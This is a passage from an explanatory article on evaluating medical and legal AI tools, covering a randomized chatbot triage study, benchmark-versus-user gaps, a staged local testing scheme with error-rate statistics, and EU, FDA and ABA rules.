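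The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally turn to at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Chatbot users had to send at least one message and could send as many as they liked.

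Everyone then chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two from any one person. Bean and colleagues registered the design and analysis of the human study in advance and later added the tests of the models alone.

### Results with and without a user

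| Model | Relevant condition named, given the full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant | Right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

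The study's abstract describes both of the chatbot users' results as no better than the control group's, but the chatbot users were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be correct.

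The groups did not differ significantly on level of care. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is nearly six percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

A participant who passed on every detail and followed the model's advice exactly would have chosen the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so better communication alone could not have fixed that result. The models' 94.9% score for identifying conditions leaves far more room for improvement through better communication, but it somewhat overstates their accuracy. The scoring does not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list of diagnoses has more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

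### What users left out and what they took away

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 points less often than when they were given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so more than half of the total drop came after the point where a model could have helped by naming the condition.

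Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though all three details would have suggested gallstones.

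The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a term that was not central to the scenario ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and gave the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants were in the UK.

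In the most serious example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of a bleed on the brain. The model was right to give that detail weight, though Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency between very similar messages. The model's advice to the first person was still unsafe, because the remaining symptoms fit meningitis, which was also on the doctors' list.

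Bean and colleagues describe people struggling to use replies that combined good and poor recommendations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some relied on the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did well, including a participant with the renal colic scenario who corrected Llama 3 when it misread the symptoms and reached the right answer.

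### Missing information is not a learned shortcut

An exam vignette contains everything the examiner thinks relevant, whereas these participants sent whatever they thought worth mentioning. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. It is a distribution shift in the input that would lower the score even of a model that used no shortcuts.

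Let *x* be the full scenario, *m* a message containing only part of it, and *y* the correct answer. The best possible accuracy from each satisfies

E[max_y P(*y* | *m*)] ≤ E[max_y P(*y* | *x*)].

Even a perfect diagnostician does no better on average with less information, and usually does worse. Li and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they deleted the symptom history from exam questions.

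A doctor would respond to a vague message by asking questions. The models' failure to get the missing facts is a weakness in interviewing, which matters in a medical assistant, but the transcripts contain no evidence that a misleading cue caused it. Giving the participants' messages to doctors would show how much of the 26-point loss was avoidable. The later loss, when a participant ignored or forgot a correct suggestion, was not a diagnostic error by the model, though a clearer reply might have prevented it.

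The two narrow replies are the most likely to reflect a shortcut, but one odd reply per cue isn't enough to tell whether they do. A doctor might also reasonably ask about infections after a trip to Saudi Arabia. A tester could replace the country with Spain, see whether the diagnosis changed, and have doctors judge whether it should have.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers often rely on two kinds of test that cost less than studies with human participants, so Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted the human results. They first selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's accuracy on these questions was higher than its users' accuracy in naming conditions, and in 26 of the 30 it was higher than their accuracy on level of care. In several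 cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with user scores. This finding is less certain than the gap between the two sets of scores, because some scenarios had very few matching exam questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single answer changed the score by 17 points. Noise of that size would hide a moderate correlation.

In the second comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. It read a scenario, described the symptoms in lay terms to one of the three models, and answered the same two questions as the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, which were at least 26 and 13 percentage points higher than the human results.

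The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Running one model ten times is a poor substitute for testing ten people, because each person forgets and emphasises different things.

Bean and colleagues describe the simulated scores for level of care as only weakly predictive of the real ones, with a regression slope of 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o. Since nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, this slope means real participants scored about 33 percentage points higher on scenarios where the simulation always succeeded than on those where it always failed. If the estimate is right, the simulation helps identify which scenarios are difficult. It did not help identify them for naming conditions, where the slopes were close to zero or slightly negative.

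A larger comparison outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), found the same bias. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators did the same kinds of task with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with people.

### How far the trial applies

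The trial's participants were not ill. They had the scenario in front of them while they wrote, and many still left out important facts. Real patients have no such text, but they can feel where the pain is and answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. They also have more reason to persist than the participants, who were paid £2.25, although fear or pain may make it harder to think. Because some of these differences favour real patients and others favour the participants, the trial's error rates could be too high or too low for real patients.

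The ten scenarios also cover only a small part of medicine. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, which people may recognise without help, and note that results might differ for rarer ones. A chatbot could be more useful where a web search is less likely to find the right page.

The study's largest limitation is the age of the models. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, before most developers had released reasoning models. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenarios. Whether their users would also do better depends on the models asking for missing facts and giving advice that people can follow, which neither exam scores nor tests of the models without users measure.

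### Newer systems tested without the public

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in early 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai soon tested it on 960 mock scenarios, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. The test involved no members of the public. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in this test the system recommended too little care in 51.6% of responses to clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of responses to cases suitable for home care.

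Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the emergency figure to 33 of 64 responses, all based on only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The prompts also required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. OpenAI objected that people normally give the chatbot more context through follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026).

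Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health in their region, so they ran the study's 60 basic vignettes on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also asked a model to rewrite each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

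| Wording and form of answer | Right level of care, all 60 vignettes | Too little care, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

When the models had to choose a lettered answer, the patient's wording did not worsen their performance overall. This fits the transcripts from Bean and colleagues, in which the main problem with users' messages was missing facts.

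Letting the models answer freely raised their apparent error rate in the emergencies to 50%. All of these errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "now". Free answers had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with one asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies but in none of the 25 replies by letter. A test that uses only one answer format can therefore make a model look much safer or more dangerous than a different format would.

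Free answers also left more for the patient to do. In 60% of them, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such conditional advice may be sensible in a conversation, but Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to supply relevant facts or to act on correct suggestions. *CARE-Bench* raises a similar concern about replies that contain sound medical content but don't make the next step clear. Only a trial with people can show how often they follow conditional advice correctly.

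One such trial, much larger than the British one, ended in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people in *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared an AI chatbot with conventional internet search for self-diagnosis and choosing care.

### Real questions from physicians

Doctors know which facts matter, so their questions to a chatbot should omit less of the important information. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). They used MedQA, HealthBench (a benchmark of open-ended health conversations) and 100 real questions from physicians. Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that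 the researchers added the physicians' questions after peer reviewers warned that the general models had trained on the benchmark answers.

The general models beat both clinical products on all three tests, including the real questions. The ranking within the general group differed between benchmarks. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini came first on MedQA with 97.4%, while GPT came first on HealthBench with 88.0% against Gemini's 79.3%. OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on MedQA and 62.6% on HealthBench.

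The physicians' questions are the strongest evidence of the three because prior exposure to benchmark answers is unlikely to explain the result. Three doctors from a panel of twelve judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, but fluency may still have influenced them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that this kind of ranking favours conversational models. UpToDate's maker criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers published only some of the questions, which makes the result hard to repeat.

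A later preprint found the opposite, that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. But OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the study's data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers, so the preprint is weak evidence against the first result. Neither comparison measured how doctors used the answers.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered questions first alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. However, the physicians worked from prepared questions, so they did not have to decide which symptoms to report. When members of the public had to do this, more than half of those sampled left something out of their first message.

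## Testing a system before it is used in a hospital or a law office

A trial with users is expensive and has little point if the system misreads the local notes, so hospitals and law firms can start with cheaper tests and continue only if the system passes them. The sequence below uses an invented example in which a hospital wants to buy a language-model tool that reads each discharge note and adds the patient's diagnoses to the medical record.

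| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the harm | Disagreement about what counts as an error | Every fault in the tool itself |
| Search for cues and leakage | Ways to get the right answer without the evidence | Cues that nobody thinks of, and whether the tool uses the known ones |
| Run paired perturbations | Whether a particular change alters the output | How often such text occurs in practice |
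| Test on local and later notes | The current error rate at this hospital | The cause of the errors, and future changes |
| Report the worst subgroup | Patients for whom the tool does badly | Groups that the hospital does not record |
| Run silently beside staff | Faults in live operation | How staff react to the output |
| Test with users, then monitor | Effects on the final record, and later decline | Rare errors and small changes |

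### Deciding what counts as an error

The hospital first has to write down who will use the list of diagnoses and for what. A false entry for epilepsy could cause a patient to lose their driving licence, and a missed one could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that provokes seizures. The hospital should also specify whether the list includes awkward cases, such as "possible pneumonia", a mother's breast cancer or a stroke ten years ago.

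A tool's error rate per note can be much higher than its error rate per diagnosis. If a tool gets 1% of diagnoses wrong and each note contains ten, about 10% of notes will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. A supplier might quote the lower figure without saying which rate it is.

The hospital should set a limit on serious errors before seeing any results, for example fewer than 1% of notes. It should also measure how often its staff make the same errors now. Clinicians then label the test notes without seeing the tool's answers. Preferably, two clinicians label each note, so that their disagreements show where the correct answer is in doubt.

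### Cues, leakage and paired edits

Some notes contain billing codes that clerks add days after the patient leaves. A tool can score well by copying diagnoses from those codes, which won't be there when it runs on the day of discharge. Testers therefore need each note as it stood when the tool would read it. Developers of legal tools need a similar check, because published judgments can reveal the outcome of the case.

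Testers can look for cues by asking ward staff about local habits and counting which words and headings appear with each diagnosis. They can also give the tool only part of a note. If the tool reports diabetes when given only a drug list containing metformin, it has inferred a diagnosis that the clinician may never have made, since doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. Buyers rarely have the supplier's training data, so they can usually search for associations only in their own notes.

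Paired edits then show whether the tool depends on a suspected cue.

| Edit to the note | Correct effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Swap the template for another ward's | None |
| Remove metformin where the note also states diabetes | None |
| Change "father had a stroke" to "patient had a stroke" | Stroke appears |
| Change "pneumonia confirmed" to "pneumonia ruled out" | Pneumonia disappears |

Edits that should change the list matter as much as edits that should not, because a tool that ignored most of the text would pass a test that used only the second kind. Testers should also run the unedited notes twice. If the lists differ for 6 of 200 notes between identical runs and for 20 after the template swap, the template probably accounts for about 14 changes, or 7% of the notes.

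### How many notes to check

The multi-site studies of clinical notes show why the supplier's own figures are not enough. For the main test, the hospital randomly selects notes about its own recent patients that were written after the supplier finished the tool. Any notes the hospital used to adjust the prompt can't be part of the test.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent notes contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

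(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the system makes no errors on 300 notes, the bound is just under 1%, so the hospital can claim an error rate "below 1%" at this level of confidence. Any errors raise the bound quickly.

| Errors found | Upper bound with 300 notes | Notes needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
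| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 775 |

Three errors in 300 notes give an observed error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. If the supplier fixes those errors and reruns the same notes, finding no errors doesn't support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The supplier has now seen the test, so the hospital needs a new sample of notes.

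Requiring no errors in 300 cases is also strict. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. To avoid rejecting good tools by chance, a hospital should plan a larger sample and allow some errors.

The formula assumes independent cases, and clinical notes often aren't independent because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. If there are *m* notes per patient and errors on the same patient's notes have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

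*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent notes. Three hundred notes from 60 patients, with ρ at 0.5, are worth about 100, so a clean result supports only "below 3%". Sampling one note per patient avoids the problem.

### Rare diagnoses and the worst subgroup

A clean result on 300 notes provides little evidence about rare conditions. If 2% of patients have epilepsy, about six of the notes will mention it. Even if the tool finds all six, it could be missing up to 39% of cases. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for such a small sample.)

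A random sample would need about 15,000 notes to include 300 epilepsy notes. The hospital can instead search for likely patients by prescription or specialist clinic and have clinicians label only those patients' notes. Searching for the word "epilepsy" would be a poor choice because it would mostly find the notes that are easiest for the tool.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of patients. Suppose 5% of patients need an interpreter, which gives 15 notes in the main sample. With no errors in those 15, the group's true error rate could still be 18%. That would add only 0.9 points to the overall rate, so the tool could meet the hospital's limit even with errors in nearly one in five of this group's notes. If a separate random sample of 60 notes from the group contained no errors, it would support a claim that the group's error rate is below 5%. An error-free sample of 300 would support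 a claim that it is below 1%.

Reporting the worst subgroup can make a system look less accurate than it is, because some group will usually look bad by chance. With 20 groups of 100 notes and a true error rate of 5% in every group, there is a 73% chance that the worst group will have nine or more errors. Testers should choose the groups beforehand and test the worst one again on new notes. At least one group should be patients for whom a known cue suggests the wrong answer, such as those who take metformin but don't have diabetes.

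### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool processes live notes while staff work as usual and never see its output. This can expose problems that tests on stored notes miss, such as notes that arrive half-finished or a new template that cuts off the list of conditions. The hospital must decide in advance what to do if the tool finds a serious diagnosis that staff have missed.

The staff's list can also contain mistakes. Suppose the tool reads 2,000 notes in a month and disagrees with staff on 160 of them. Clinicians review all 160 and find that the tool is wrong in 60. They also review a random 300 of the 1,840 notes where the tool and staff agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake that both made. They find no errors in the 300, but up to 1% of the 1,840 notes, or about 18, could still contain a shared mistake. The tool's error rate for the month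 was therefore between about 3.0% and 3.9%.

A law firm can test a research tool by having lawyers research a question in the usual way while a colleague puts the same question to the tool, and comparing the results afterwards. The questions should come from the firm's own jurisdiction, and some should concern law that changed after the model's training ended. A small firm may need years to collect 300 such questions.

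### Testing with users and monitoring afterwards

Even a tool that does well in a silent trial may not help the people who use it, as the randomised study of public chatbots found. The hospital could give the tool's list to a random half of its clinicians and compare the final records from both groups. Planting known errors in some lists would show how many the clinicians catch. If the tool gets 3% of notes wrong and clinicians catch 80% of those errors, 0.6% of notes end up wrong. Clinicians may catch fewer errors as they get used to a tool that is usually right, so a short trial can overstate how well human review will work later.

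After the launch, reviewers need to keep checking random notes. Suppose they check 50 a month and investigate whenever they find three or more errors. If the usual error rate is 2%, they will have about one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 6%, they have a 58% chance of noticing in any one month and a 93% chance within three months. A small monthly sample can detect a large increase in errors fairly soon, but it would probably miss an increase from 2% to 3% for a long time.

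With less effort, the hospital can monitor every note by tracking the share of patients with each diagnosis, note length and the number of empty lists. A sudden change in these figures is a reason to investigate, although the cause may be a flu outbreak rather than a fault. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the hospital should repeat the paired edits and the local test.

If the tool adds a false diagnosis to the record, a doctor may also copy it into the next discharge note, where the tool will find it again. Reviewers who read only the latest note would then count the entry as correct, so they need to check the original test results for some patients.

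### What published benchmarks can add

Public benchmarks can help a buyer choose which tools to test. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines 35 medical benchmarks in five areas: clinical decisions, notes, communication with patients, research and administration. Programs check the answers to some tasks against a fixed key, and a panel of language models grades open-ended text. The benchmarks cover far more of a hospital's work than exam questions do. But a good average may hide a poor result on extraction, and none of the scores measures the error rate on the buyer's own notes.

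OpenAI developed HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations, with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). For each conversation, the physicians wrote criteria that add or subtract points, and a language model checks which of them a reply meets. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and compliance with instructions.

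A points system can give a dangerous reply a respectable score. In a hypothetical case, telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points and six smaller criteria earn 5 each. A reply that meets only the six smaller criteria scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. The survey reports that the leading models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was about a third lower, and the models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. HealthBench also scores only the reply, so it cannot measure whether a person would understand it or act on it.

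*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks collected from lawyers and other contributors. An earlier plan for the project, *LegalBench* (2022), classifies tasks by a framework taught in law schools, in which a lawyer identifies the issue, states the rule, applies it to the facts and draws a conclusion. Most tasks have short inputs and a fixed answer that a program can check, but experts grade the written explanations in the tasks on applying a rule.

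LegalBench can show, for example, that a model is good at classifying contract clauses but weak at applying a rule. It does not test for most of the failures found in the commercial research tools, because its tasks do not require the model to search a database, check that a case is still good law or reject a question based on a false premise. Much of the benchmark concerns American law. The 2022 plan describes the tasks as a technical assessment of tools that might assist lawyers, not a test of whether a model could replace them.

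### Which systems the EU's rules cover

The EU's AI Act places its main testing duties on "high-risk" systems. According to MDCG (2025), the official group that coordinates European device rules, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine it. This includes devices in classes IIa, IIb and III. European rules generally put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so the discharge-note tool would probably be high-risk if doctors relied on its list, but it might not be a medical device at all if clerks used it only for billing. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption are not high-risk under this rule, although their errors could harm patients just as much.

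Some medical uses count as high-risk because they are on a separate list in the Act, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients. The European Commission also gives the example of a public authority's system that decides who is eligible for preventive screening.

In the courts, the duties apply to systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples such as drafting judgments and selecting precedents based on the facts of a case. A search engine for case law can be exempt, as can a system that only extracts facts from claims and groups similar claims. The exemption for extraction is generous, since an extraction error can mislead a judge even if the system recommends nothing. The category covers courts and alternative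 dispute resolution, so it does not include research tools for law firms.

Human review of the output does not change a system's status, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026. An organisation such as a hospital or court can also take on the developer's duties when it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, such as setting up an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency patients, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

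### What those rules require of a test

*Article 15* of the Act (European Commission) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and developers must protect them, where appropriate, against inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes.

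Other articles come closer to requiring a test for distribution shift. Article 9 requires developers to test a system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires data, including test data, that take account of the place and setting where the system will be used. A developer that tested a tool for Polish hospitals only on American notes would have trouble complying with Article 10.

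None of these articles mentions shortcuts or requires paired edits, a minimum sample size or a test at the buyer's hospital. The developer chooses the measures, the thresholds and the cues to investigate. Finck (2025) identifies shortcomings in the robustness rules and looks to technical standards and benchmarks to address them. According to Data Protection Report, European standards bodies had published drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management by May 2026, but most other standards were still in preparation. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, includes a question about whether the developer has tested the system under "difficult or imperfect conditions", but a developer could answer yes after testing it only on text with spelling mistakes.

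The duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including courts and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption has a weakness for tools that read clinical notes, because their performance can fall when a hospital's notes and patients change, even if their design stays the same.

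Under the same regulation, developers of medical devices will be able to test them in real conditions before sale, alone or with a hospital. If someone else turns a company's general system into a high-risk one, the company must explain the system's known failures and provide access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited that use. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Under strict conditions, developers and users may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which removes one obstacle to subgroup tests.

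The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. In September 2026, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act. According to the consultancy Donawa, the industry body MedTech Europe wants the AI requirements applied through device law, without a second assessment.

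### American rules for clinical software

In the United States, some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it as one before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets this exclusion, which has four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not analyse medical images or signals. The software must also work with medical information and make recommendations to health professionals, not patients. Finally, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

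The discharge-note tool might meet the last criterion by showing the sentence behind each diagnosis. A doctor could then spot a false entry for epilepsy, but would have no sentence to check for a diagnosis the tool missed. Reviewing the basis for an answer is also less useful when the model's stated reasons leave out what influenced it, as happened in many of the MedFuzz cases.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence and that the FDA revised it without asking for public comment. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). For software that counts as a device, an FDA draft of January 2025 made nonbinding recommendations that developers of AI-enabled devices report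 results for subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor performance after release. If the tool is not a device, the hospital's own tests may be the only independent ones before it is used.

### What lawyers have to check

Legal research tools have no comparable approval system, so the main safeguard is the lawyer's professional duty. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers could breach their duty of competence if they rely on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review," as quoted in Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512 Generative AI Lawyers Guide*. They must also have a "reasonable understanding" of the technology and keep that understanding current, as Foley's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI* explains.

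The opinion encourages a form of local testing. In its example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many contracts first reads a smaller set and compares them with the tool's summaries. If those are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the rest. Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI ABA Formal Opinion 512* adds that tools made for legal practice may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with them.

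The opinion does not say how large the smaller set should be. If a lawyer checks 20 contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 14%. Good experience with a tool is also weak evidence unless the lawyer checked its earlier answers, and the commercial products made errors even though they were designed for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* also lists a duty to protect clients' confidential information, which may limit the documents a firm can use in a test.

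In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. This check can catch an invented case or one that does not support the argument. It is less likely to catch a relevant case that the tool missed, so the lawyer has to search for those separately. The duty concerns the lawyer's work and does not require anyone to measure how a tool behaves when the wording or the law changes.

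### The cost for small hospitals and firms

A serious objection to this testing is that small organisations do not have enough staff for it. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of 300 notes, the main test alone takes 100 hours, and every subgroup adds more. The number of notes depends on how low an error rate the hospital wants to establish, not on its size, so a hospital with 50 beds needs the same 300 as one with 1,000 but has far fewer people to read them.

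Several hospitals could share the work. If ten of them label 30 notes each and find no errors, the pooled 300 notes support an average error rate below 1%, while each hospital's own 30 notes support only a rate below 10%. Pooling works well for finding faults that would appear everywhere. Each hospital still needs some notes of its own, because pooling could miss a failure at a single site like the smallest hospital in the NYU readmission study, where predictions for later patients were close to guessing.

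Suppliers could also pay for more of the testing. A group of small buyers could make a contract conditional on subgroup results, an external test and notice of every model change. The EU's relief for small businesses mostly simplifies technical documentation and quality management for developers, so it does little for a small hospital that buys a finished tool.

Testing in stages saves work when a tool is bad. If the highest acceptable error rate is 1%, three errors in the first 30 notes are enough to stop the test, because a tool with that error rate would make three or more only about 0.3% of the time. Showing that a good tool is safe takes much longer. A hospital that can't run the full test could use the tool for something less risky, such as highlighting sentences for a doctor to read, while the doctor enters the diagnoses. The hospital would still need to check that doctors don't stop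 reading the rest of the note.
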